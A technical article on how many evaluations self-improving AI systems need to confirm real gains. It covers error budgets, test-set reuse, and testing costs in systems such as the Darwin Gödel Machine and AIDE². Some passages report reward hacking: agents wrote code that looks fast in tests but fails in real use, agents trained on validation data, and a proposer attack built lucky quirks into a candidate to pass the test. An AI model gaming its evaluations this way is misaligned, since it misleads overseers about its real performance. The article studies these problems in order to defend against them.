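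The percentages of false promotions are uncertain because 120 problems are too few to judge a small edit. At a discordance rate of 10%, a real one-point improvement would show no gain on that many problems about 40% of the time. The difference between 13 or more promotions and almost none is much larger than this uncertainty, but it comes from prompt edits to one family of small models. ZayxShawn argues that the rule should work in other loops but has not tested it there.

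### One error budget for a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine starts with a total error budget δ for the entire run. The k-th test gets a share αₖ, and the shares must add up to no more than δ. For a run with no planned end, one possible choice is

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)),

which gives the tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the budget. The probability that the run ever makes a false promotion is then at most δ, since it cannot exceed the sum of the error probabilities of the tests. The system can first screen candidates on development data without using any of the budget. Once it opens a confirmation test, it has to set aside the share before seeing the results, and it can't recover that share if the test fails or crashes.

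Later tests therefore need more data. With δ at 5% and a discordance rate of 10%, having an 80% chance of confirming a one-point gain requires about 7,800 tasks in the first test, 17,000 in the tenth and 28,000 in the hundredth. A hundred such tests, each with new tasks, would use more than two million tasks. ZayxShawn objects that an agent rarely has a stream of fresh labelled data.

Wu and colleagues also consider drawing repeatedly from a fixed pool of tasks. The tester freezes a candidate, then draws tasks from the pool at random, with replacement, and runs both versions on them. The test is valid even if the candidate was adapted to earlier results, but it only shows that the candidate is better on average over the pool. In the voting example, the new version answers 60% of the 1,000 questions correctly, so the test would confirm its advantage on those questions but provide no evidence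 about others.

In a simulation with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, Wu and colleagues had a system choose how finely to divide an interval when integrating functions numerically. Accepting any candidate that did better on eight screening tasks led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false promotions and reached a slightly higher final success rate (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it used almost nine times as many paired evaluations. Separate tests at the 5% level did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations.

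They also simulated candidates with invented gains, some positive, some zero and some negative. In four settings, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false promotion with separate 5% tests, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the shared budget. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect, so they would have done little harm. The stricter levels also blocked real improvements. In one setting with small gains, runs accepted an average of 0.32 improvements with the shared budget and 1.30 without it. The acceptance rate was low partly because the stake in this particular betting test was too large for such small gains.

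Wu and colleagues tried the rule in a short experiment on a real model, an image classifier that they trained and then continued training with several learning rates. In 25,000 paired draws from a pool of 49,968 images, the first selected candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse was true 954 times, so the candidate passed easily. A second candidate, trained from the first, was 0.43 points ahead on the development data. In its confirmation test, however, it won 401 of the draws where only one model was right and lost 405, so the system kept the incumbent. Two tests are too few to measure the rule's error rate.

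Wu and colleagues also prove that a run of this kind will eventually stop accepting changes if no test can provide more than a fixed amount of evidence. The shares of the budget shrink so quickly that the expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is finite. But for tests of up to 512 observations, their upper limit on that number is 2⁵¹² × δ, which is too large to help predict when a real system would stop.

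### Dividing the budget among possible histories

REUSE uses the same n test tasks for the entire run. The proposer receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, and not scores or results on individual tasks. The proposer may use separate development data without restriction.

With this restriction, the candidates in any round depend on the test tasks only through the earlier decisions. If we fix a possible list of those decisions, we could in principle work out the next candidates without looking at the test tasks, so an ordinary test of those candidates would be valid. Because the tester doesn't know in advance which list will occur, REUSE divides the error budget among all the tests that could arise, including tests that are never run.

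Suppose there are K candidates per round and p promotions before round t. The promotions could have fallen in any p of the previous t − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is therefore C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. Each comparison in round t gets the error level

δ(t, p) = α/[t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

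The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) spread the budget over all rounds and all numbers of promotions. The exponent of K is p + 1 instead of p because the current round also has K candidates. The error levels sum to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

For pass/fail tasks, REUSE applies a paired test to the tasks on which the two versions differ. The smallest gain that it can reliably detect is about

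√(2d × ln(2/δ(t, p))/n),

where d is the discordance rate. Take n = 10,000, K = 8, d = 10% and α = 0.05. In round 1, the error level is 0.05/(2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or 0.0016. The logarithm is 7.15, and the smallest detectable gain is √(0.2 × 7.15/10,000), or 1.2 points.

In round 200, after three promotions, there are about 1.3 million ways to place the promotions and 512 ways to assign them to candidates. The error level falls to about 10⁻¹⁷ and the logarithm rises to 39.7, so the smallest detectable gain is 2.8 points.

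| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories with that many promotions | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 660 million | 2.8 |
| 200 | 6 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 |

A run that has rejected every candidate has only one possible history, so its threshold rises slowly. Promotions raise the threshold much more, and promotions come when the system has already made some of its easier improvements.

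Detecting a gain of 1.2 points in round 200, after three promotions, would take a test set of about 55,000 tasks. Using new tasks in every round removes the factors for earlier promotions, but by the same formula it would take about four million tasks over 200 rounds. Reuse therefore takes fewer tasks, but it takes more runs. Running eight candidates on 55,000 tasks in each of 200 rounds takes about 89 million runs, while using new tasks takes about 36 million, including the incumbent's runs. Reuse makes sense when good tasks are scarce and running them is cheap.

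The threshold must rise somewhat if the guarantee is to hold for every proposer, because even accept-or-reject answers reveal something about the test tasks. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that takes a small real improvement and adds an arbitrary quirk that has no effect on average. It chooses the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to help on the test tasks. After enough promotions, it combines the lucky quirks into one candidate with no true gain, much as in the voting example. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of rules that promote a candidate when its lead exceeds a threshold, this attack almost always succeeds unless the required evidence grows roughly in proportion to p × ln(Kt/p). The required evidence in REUSE grows at about this rate. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not show that every rule for pass/fail tasks must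 increase the required evidence this fast.

The guarantee also requires that the test tasks played no part in building the initial system or the proposer. A public benchmark whose questions appeared in a model's training data fails this condition, and limiting feedback afterwards cannot fix the problem.

### Two hundred rounds with eight acceptance rules

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules on predicting whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. A language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program, such as a different learning rate or set of input features. The researchers ran each rule 30 times at each of two test-set sizes, with 200 rounds per run. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 examples that none of the rules used. The table shows six of the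 eight rules, with gains in percentage points over the starting program.

| Acceptance rule | Gain, n = 2,000 | False promotions | Gain, n = 10,000 | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of eight | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| Highest score, editing one of the four best versions | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| Highest score, parents chosen as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 34 of 193 | 4.03 | 18 of 217 |
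| Separate tests at 5% | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

At worst, 20.7% of promotions under a common rule were false. REUSE made no false promotions and still matched the final gain of the rule that takes the highest score. The Bonferroni rule also avoided false promotions, but with 2,000 test examples it gained only 2.35 points. At a discordance rate of 10%, it would require an observed lead of about 2.8 points, which a single change to the program rarely achieves.

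REUSE's proposer first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it for testing only when its gain there was convincing. REUSE reached its result this way, not by setting a lower threshold. In a follow-up experiment with the same settings and a test set of 2,000, REUSE used the test set about four times per run. The drafts combined several changes, so each promotion gained 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the highest-score rule.

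Running fewer tests also gives each one a larger share of the budget. If the system submits one candidate each time, the smallest detectable gain at the fourth test after three promotions is 1.4 points with n = 10,000, half the figure for round 200 above.

Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that edited the incumbent directly and used the test set in every round. It made 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni rule's 1.3 and 6.5. We would expect this from a rule that guards against more possibilities. The Bonferroni rule might have gained much more with the same screened drafts, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

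The researchers weakened the screening and cut the development set to 500 examples to check whether the final test added anything to the screening. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the incumbent, and none of its 47 promotions was false. When they removed the test, the loop made six false promotions, the worst of which lost 0.56 points. Both versions ended with about the same gain.

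REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain since the start of the run. Comparing the final version directly with the starting one gave an average certified gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 test examples and 5.3 points with 10,000, when the true gains were about 7. Adding up the gains certified at each promotion gave only 0.9 and 2.7 points, because a margin of error is subtracted every time.

All of these results come from one classification dataset and a simple program with about a dozen settings. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and the further training of language models next. Each run costs far more in those areas, and a test set of 10,000 tasks would be unusually large.

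### How much overfitting happens in practice

A proposer could use the voting attack to overfit a reused benchmark, but ordinary research has usually produced much less overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the example of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark with 50,000 test images. Researchers had reported hundreds of results on it, yet the best models also did well on a newly collected test set. This is partly because overfitting is harder when a question has many possible answers.

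In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's machine-learning competitions as clear evidence of overfitting, because scores often fell when the organisers used a new test set at the end. But Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, cite a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Results on tuning are also fairly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which researchers chose a model's settings by its validation score. About 60% of the runs showed no loss from overfitting to the validation data.

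Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings on the test set. They tried 30 random settings per run for 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing on the test set inflated every model's average score, but in 35 of the 40 cases the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When they tuned all the models this way, the best model stayed the same on every benchmark, and only two neighbouring pairs changed places. The rankings changed much more when they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data.

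This experiment measures the effect of luck when picking the best of 30 settings. It includes no feedback, because random search ignores earlier scores when it chooses each setting. Fregonara and colleagues expect that methods that learn from earlier evaluations could overfit more.

Reuse can even reduce the number of false promotions when the proposer learns nothing from the scores. An incumbent that was promoted by luck keeps its lucky score on the same tasks, so the next useless candidate has to be luckier to replace it. Suppose eight useless candidates arrive in each of 200 rounds, their scores never tie, and each version always gets the same score on the same tasks. The highest-score rule would then make about six false promotions. With new tasks in every round, it would make about 178, because the incumbent's lucky score would not carry over to the next round.

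The loops in the forest experiment did use feedback from the test set, but they overfitted only a little. With 2,000 test examples, the rule that takes the highest score of eight overstated its final gain by 0.43 points, when the true gain was 7.04, even though about a fifth of its promotions were false.

Bertran and colleagues tested more capable proposers, research agents that used Anthropic's Claude Opus, on eight problems ranging from census data to language modelling. The agents could see numerical validation scores, and over as many as several hundred rounds these stayed close to the scores on data that the agents never used. When the agents received one-bit feedback instead of numerical scores, their final models were at least as good on all eight problems. This suggests that hiding the scores, as REUSE does, may do little harm to a capable proposer's results.

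Researchers have proposed that good research strategies overfit little because the strategies are short. To test this, they had another model summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but could not access the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result. A message that short cannot carry much information about particular validation examples.

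The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some trained directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these gains. Treating failure to reproduce a result as a sign of overfitting identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

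## What self-improving systems spend on evaluation

Most self-improving systems have used simpler acceptance rules than REUSE or the Statistical Gödel Machine, with no guaranteed limit on false promotions. We can still work out from the number of runs behind each decision how large an improvement must be before the rule will usually detect it.

### AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. It trained a neural network continuously on recent games. Every 1,000 training steps, it saved a new version of the network and played it against the best version so far. If the new version won more than 55% of 400 games, it became the best version and generated the next training games.

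Passing this gate took at least 221 wins. The chance of that depends on the new version's true win rate against the incumbent:

| True win rate | Chance of replacing the incumbent |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 57% | 78% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate kept out nearly all useless versions, but it also rejected about nine in ten versions that would win 52% of their games. At δ = 0.05, identifying the stronger of two players when one wins 52% of games takes at least 2,650 games on average, over six times as many as the gate used. Stockfish's developers look for even smaller gains and often need more than 100,000 games to test one patch.

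Rejecting a small gain did little harm because training continued from the latest version whether or not it passed. If each new version added two percentage points to the win rate against the same incumbent, the fourth would win 58% of its games and have an 88% chance of passing. The 400 evaluation games were also few compared with the 25,000 that the best version played against itself in each iteration.

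DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no gate. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it kept one network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest version. It overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, and at Go it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after eight. A gate was therefore not necessary to reach this level. AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, so we can't tell from its success whether the gate had helped AlphaGo Zero.

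Continuous training can skip testing each update because the updates are small and later ones can correct a bad one. But a single edit to a program's code can stop it from working at all. Zhang and colleagues found that only 51.3% of the agents the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests

In each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent from an archive edits its own code to produce a new agent, but their language model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

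The agents were tested in stages so that bad ones would attempt few tasks. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. It attempted another 140 only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two agents in the archive.

Sixty tasks cost about $350, or $5.83 each. The gap each stage could detect also depends on how often an agent and its parent get different outcomes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs and found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, a discordance rate of about 22%.

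| Tasks attempted | Cost per agent | Smallest observed lead that can be significant | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $58 | 60 points | 67 points |
| 60 | $350 | 10 | 17 |
| 200 | $1,170 | 3 | 9 |

The 67 points are calculated on the assumption that the better agent solves every task that the other solves. The other two figures in that column come from the paired formula with a discordance rate of 22%.

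Few edits are this good. He found that the score rose by an average of 1.1 points from parent to child, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Rerunning the same tasks may produce noise with a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, which would leave a standard deviation of about 6.4 points for the real differences between edits. An edit one standard deviation better than average would therefore add 7 or 8 points, and a test on 60 tasks would usually fail to confirm the improvement.

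Chance also decides many cases at the 40% threshold. If we treat the 60 tasks as independent draws, an agent with a true success rate of 35% exceeds the threshold 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 45% fails to exceed it 26% of the time.

These errors matter less than they would in a system with a single incumbent. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, and an agent's score only affects how often it becomes a parent. An agent that scores 50% gets 1.9 times the selection weight of one that scores 40%, if they have the same number of working children. An agent's weight halves after its first working child. An agent that scores too high by chance therefore has a few extra children, but it doesn't displace the others.

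Even tests this coarse can drive a lot of progress. The best score rose from 20% to 50% over the run. In He's simulation of the run, the edits' true effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits, and the median highest score was 51%. Selecting among edits that average no improvement is therefore enough to explain the rise, though the real proposer's edits may have been better than that. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the archive, in which every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score. In He's analysis of the logs from that version, the highest score was only 23.3% after 80 iterations.

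A rise from 20% to 50% is easy to confirm, since the minimum at δ = 0.05 is only about 42 runs. The size of the rise is less certain because the tasks used to measure it also guided the search. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored 14.0% and 14.2% respectively, so the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks but 16.5 on the full benchmark.

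Confirming a single small step could have cost more than the entire run. With a discordance rate of 22%, detecting a one-percentage-point improvement with 80% power takes about 17,000 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500. At $5.83 per task, 17,000 tasks would cost about $100,000, even if the parent's results are already available. But the cost depends heavily on the benchmark and the model. On Polyglot, with the cheaper o3-mini, 60 tasks cost $5, so 17,000 would cost about $1,400.

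*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) uses similar stages but runs the top two agents on all 500 tasks. At the same discordance rate, this reduces the smallest detectable gap to about 6 points. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks, compared with 71.8% for the best comparable human-designed system. This difference of four tasks is too small for the benchmark to show which is better.

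### Spreading single tasks over a tree of agents

Fixed stages can waste runs, because an agent that fails the first nine tasks of a 50-task stage still has to attempt the other 41. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing after every run whether to test one agent on one more task or create a new agent.

It creates a new agent whenever N^α is at least the number of agents it has, where N is the number of runs so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a system with 20 agents adds another once it reaches 400 total runs, an average of 20 per agent. With 40 agents, it adds another at 1,600 total runs, an average of 40 per agent. The average number of runs per agent therefore rises as the search goes on.

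The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, then tests the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for an agent with few results and narrow for one with many. An agent that has failed all nine of its tasks would beat one with six successes in ten only about once in 350 draws, so it would get few further runs. As the budget runs out, the system narrows all the distributions to concentrate testing on the leading agents.

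At the end, the system returns the agent whose distribution has the highest value at a low percentile, which protects against choosing an agent that was lucky in a few runs. At the 5th percentile, for instance, an agent with 60 successes in 100 runs has a value of 52%, and one with three successes in three runs has 47%.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent from this system scored 56.67%, while the best agents from two earlier methods scored 53.33% and 50%. The search used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used about 1,200. The reduction in CPU time is a clearer advantage than the higher score, because the agent led the better earlier method by only two tasks, and a paired test needs a lead of at least six to show a significant difference.

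### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

AIDE², which the company Weco AI released in September 2026, rewrites an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIDE² tests each rewrite. The rewritten agent gets a set of research tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and a fixed dollar budget for each. It sees a public score while it works. AIDE² then grades the agent's final solutions on private data, averages the grades over tasks and repeated runs, and accepts the rewrite if its average is higher than the current agent's by any margin.

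Testing the rewrites cost much more than writing them, so Srikanth and colleagues used a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, inside the agents under test and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, to propose the rewrites.

In eight days, the system produced 100 agents, including the initial one, and accepted seven rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One repeat run accepted two rewrites and another accepted four.

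The number of acceptances is weak evidence of progress. If all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the k-th grade would be the highest so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of acceptances would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or 4.2. The three actual runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. Some rewrites had bugs and got no grade, which would lower the expected number a little.

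The size of the gain is better evidence. The top scorer among 100 equally good agents would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average by luck, so noise alone would typically produce a rise of 0.075 only if its standard deviation were about 0.03. Single steps are harder to trust because the seven accepted steps averaged only 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs.

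The system grades each agent only once, so an incumbent that scores well by luck raises the bar for every later rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues warn that "a single noisy comparison can derail the outer loop's subsequent search". The private data did provide some protection against overfitting to the public score, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on that score.

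Srikanth and colleagues then tested several agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. We can express each difference in standard errors using their means and standard errors. The agent from step 47 was the fifth accepted rewrite, and the one from step 85 was the last.

| Benchmark | Runs of each agent | Initial agent to step 85 | Step 47 to step 85 | Human-designed agent to step 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
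| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 100 | +7.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 66 | +3.5 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 54 | +3.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 3 | +2.6 | −0.9 | +2.0 |

Every benchmark except ALE-Bench had only three runs per task, so the standard errors are uncertain, and a difference should be about 2.8 standard errors, rather than 2, before we treat it as real. By that standard, the whole sequence of rewrites clearly improved the agent on three benchmarks. The weather result is also encouraging, because the later agents found a strong solution in all three runs and the initial agent did so in at most one.

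There is much less evidence for the last two rewrites. They helped on ALE-Bench, but on the other three benchmarks the agent from step 85 was no better than the one from step 47. The step 85 agent's lead over the human-designed agent is also clear only on ALE-Bench, which had the most runs and cost up to $500 per agent.

The same problem affects a finding about reward hacking, which here means writing code that looks fast in an isolated test but loses most of its speed, or crashes, in real use. The initial agent hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the last agent in 12 (32%) and the human-designed agent in 15 (39%). The three-case difference between the last agent and the human-designed one is too small for any paired test to confirm. The fall from 21 to 12 would be significant at the 5% level if the last agent hacked in at most four cases where the initial one had not.

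An accepted rewrite can also contain useless parts, because the test applies to the whole agent. The final agent included a rule for avoiding solutions that scored high by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

### Is the successor a better improver?

An agent that is better at its tasks may not be better at improving agents. Testing the ability to improve agents takes far more compute because each observation is a complete improvement run, with many candidates and thousands of noisy scores. Chance affects which edits the agent proposes, which ones the system accepts, and what later edits build on.

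Srikanth and colleagues tried such a test, which they called the ignition test. They ran six 50-step searches from the same starting agent. The agent from step 47 proposed the rewrites in three of them, and the human-designed agent did so in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Searches using the step-47 agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but the researchers considered the results inconclusive. They said a firmer answer would be prohibitively expensive because it would take more searches and a held-out evaluation of the final agent from each.

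As with training procedures, the Gaussian bound at δ = 0.05 requires at least 17 searches on average if the two improvers differ by one standard deviation of the final grade, and at least 68 if they differ by half a standard deviation. At the speed of the original run, a 50-step search takes about four days, so running 68 searches one after another would take nine months. With three searches per improver, even a tester who knew the standard deviation would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than 2.3 standard deviations.

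Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents edit themselves, with a version in which the initial agent made all the edits. The best SWE-bench score was 50% with self-editing and 39% with the fixed editor. The researchers attributed the difference to self-improvement, but the public logs contain only one run of each version. In He's simulations, where edits had no average effect, 90% of self-editing runs had a best score between 37% and 65%, and 90% of fixed-editor runs had one between 31% and 59%. These ranges imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so confirming a true difference of 11 points would take at least ten runs and cost about $160,000.

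The actual spread may be smaller. Three runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but a sample that small is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.2 to 14 points.

A tester can get more observations for the same money by looking at individual edits. He did this and found no sign that better agents made better edits. The average gain per edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. This evidence is also limited. The gain per edit has a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so detecting an average gain of one point takes about 400 edits, but the SWE-bench run provided only 39 parent-child comparisons.

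Self-editing produced a working agent more often than the fixed editor did, with reported rates of 49% compared with 33% on SWE-bench and 75% compared with 23% on Polyglot. The fixed editor also became less reliable as the agents it was editing changed. Telling 49% from 33% takes at least about 160 attempts, which is the number in two runs of 80 iterations. A tester can therefore measure reliability, one part of the ability to improve agents, with a reasonable number of attempts, although this doesn't measure how much the working edits help.

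An agent's task score needs little compute to measure, but it is a weak predictor of how good the agent's descendants will eventually become. Wang and colleagues compared several measures with the descendants' eventual quality, and the score-based measures that earlier systems used had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, while some agents with modest scores had good ones. Noise must account for part of this weak relationship, since measurement error lowers any correlation.

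The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. This measure had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. It needs no extra runs, because the system has to test the descendants anyway. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a later system that uses the same measure.

However, pooling descendants' results does not isolate an agent's ability to make improvements. Descendants inherit most of their code, so a good agent can have good descendants even if its edits add nothing. In He's analysis, a parent's lead of ten points corresponded to a lead of about 6.5 points for its child. A new agent also has no descendants yet, so the pooled results provide little evidence about the successor a team is considering.

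Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew how good each agent's descendants would become could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. One assumption is that only self-modification uses up the budget, so tests don't count against it. The theorem explains why the quality of descendants is worth estimating, but it doesn't account for the testing needed to estimate it.

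### Screening edits before running them

If most edits are useless, a system can save runs by predicting which ones are worth testing. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, built a simple predictor that uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers summarising the edit's text. At each step, the predictor ranks eight proposed edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

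The predictor first has to learn from tested examples. In each run, Darzi and colleagues made 96 edits and tested each one four times on 16 programming tasks, which took 6,144 evaluations. That was 66% of the total budget on Polyglot and 72% on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems. The rest went to 24 steps of search and some initial tests. With the same total budget, a search that chose parents by Thompson sampling, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, could test 144 edits on Polyglot or 176 on HumanEval+.

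The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34), but they can still help choose edits. If edit quality is roughly normally distributed, picking the edit with the best prediction out of eight gains about 1.42ρ standard deviations over a random choice, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and quality. For edits as variable as those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the gain is 1.6 to 3.1 points per edit. Running all eight on 60 tasks would gain about 8 points, but would take eight times as many runs as testing one.

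Darzi and colleagues repeated each search twelve times. On held-out HumanEval+ tasks with GPT-4o, the final agents averaged 87.0% with the predictor and 85.1% with Thompson sampling. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the predictor may have had no effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 86.6% and 86.5%. With GPT-4o, the predictor beat a version that used only the parent's success rate by 2.8 points (interval 0.7 to 5.0).

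Confirming a true advantage of 1.9 points over Thompson sampling with 80% power would take about 41 searches with each method, or roughly 700,000 evaluations. The problems were short programming tasks, and a self-improving system would rarely run that many evaluations to choose its own search method.

Better proposals would also reduce the need for testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually bases an edit on the log of one failed task, which it picks at random. In one analysis, 12 of 145 such edits repaired the chosen task, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. The log therefore had no detectable effect on which tasks the edit repaired. Relevant feedback did help in a controlled experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, which repaired a failed question 20 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar failure. However, such repairs did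 not reliably improve the model's results on new questions.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets the editor compare several attempts at once, either one agent's attempts at different tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. The logs come from tests the system has already run, so the comparisons require no extra evaluations. On Polyglot, the system raised the score of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around it. If such comparisons lead to larger improvements per edit, each improvement also takes fewer evaluations to confirm.

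## Whether the bounds limit recursive self-improvement

The size of each improvement matters even more over a whole run than in a single test. Suppose a system starts near a 50% success rate and confirms every step at δ = 0.05 on fresh tasks. Reaching a total gain of G in steps of size Δ takes G/Δ steps, and each step takes at least about 4.24/Δ² runs. The minimum for the whole run is therefore

4.24 × G/Δ³.

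Gaining ten points in ten one-point steps takes about 424,000 runs, while two five-point steps take about 3,400. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), 21,730 agent runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the ten small steps would cost about $780,000 and the two large ones about $6,300.

These minimums assume that every candidate is a real improvement. If half the candidates are a point worse, the system has to test twice as many. Keeping the chance of any error in ten tests to 5% also requires a stricter error limit for each test, which raises the total from 424,000 to about 885,000 runs.

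The case that the bounds limit self-improvement is strongest if gains shrink as a system matures. Suppose the first improvement is five points and each later one is half the size of the last. The first four add 9.4 points in total and take about 144,000 runs to confirm. The fifth adds 0.3 points and takes about 434,000. Testing then becomes the main expense, even if candidates are expensive to produce. If producing a candidate costs as much as 1,000 runs, testing makes up 30% of the cost of a ten-point improvement and 98% of the cost of a one-point improvement.

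A more intelligent proposer doesn't change the number of runs needed to detect a given gap, because the theorem depends only on how much evidence the results provide. It may find larger improvements or make fewer bad proposals, but a one-point improvement remains just as hard to detect. Even a system with unlimited access to real tasks still has to attempt 42,400 of them. If each takes a day and 1,000 can run at once, one decision takes six weeks.

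### Improving without confirmation

The bounds limit how quickly a tester can be confident that a change is an improvement. A system can improve without that confidence. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the incumbent, and the system runs each version 1,000 times and keeps the higher scorer. It accepts 67% of the better candidates and 33% of the worse ones, so it gains an average of

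½ × (0.67 − 0.33) = 0.17 points a round.

Confirming at the 5% level gains 0.45 points a round but takes at least 42,400 runs, compared with 2,000 without confirmation. In the runs needed for one confirmed decision, the unconfirmed rule can complete 21 rounds and gain 3.6 points on average, about eight times as much. However, about a third of the changes it accepts are harmful, and roughly one time in ten the system is worse after 21 rounds than it was at the start.

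Noise still slows this kind of progress. If the candidates differ from the incumbent by a tenth of a point instead of a full point, the average gain per round falls to about a hundredth of what it was. But the total testing needed for a given gain grows as 1/Δ², compared with 1/Δ³ when each step is confirmed, so the advantage over confirmation rises from a factor of eight to more than 80.

If producing candidates took no resources, the best strategy would be to test each one very little and try as many as possible. When tests are this weak, the average gain per round grows with the square root of the number of runs. Calculus then shows that, when production does take resources, the system should use about as many to test a candidate as to produce it.

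With 2,000 runs per round, the unconfirmed rule makes the system worse on average if fewer than about a third of the candidates are better than the current system. The table compares this rule with three stricter ones, again assuming that every candidate is either one point better or one point worse.

| Rule | Runs per candidate | Average gain per 100,000 runs, half good | Average gain per 100,000 runs, one in five good |
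|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | 2,000 | 8.6 points | −6.4 points |
| Require a lead of 0.9 points | 8,000 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Wald's test between −1 and +1 | 13,000 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
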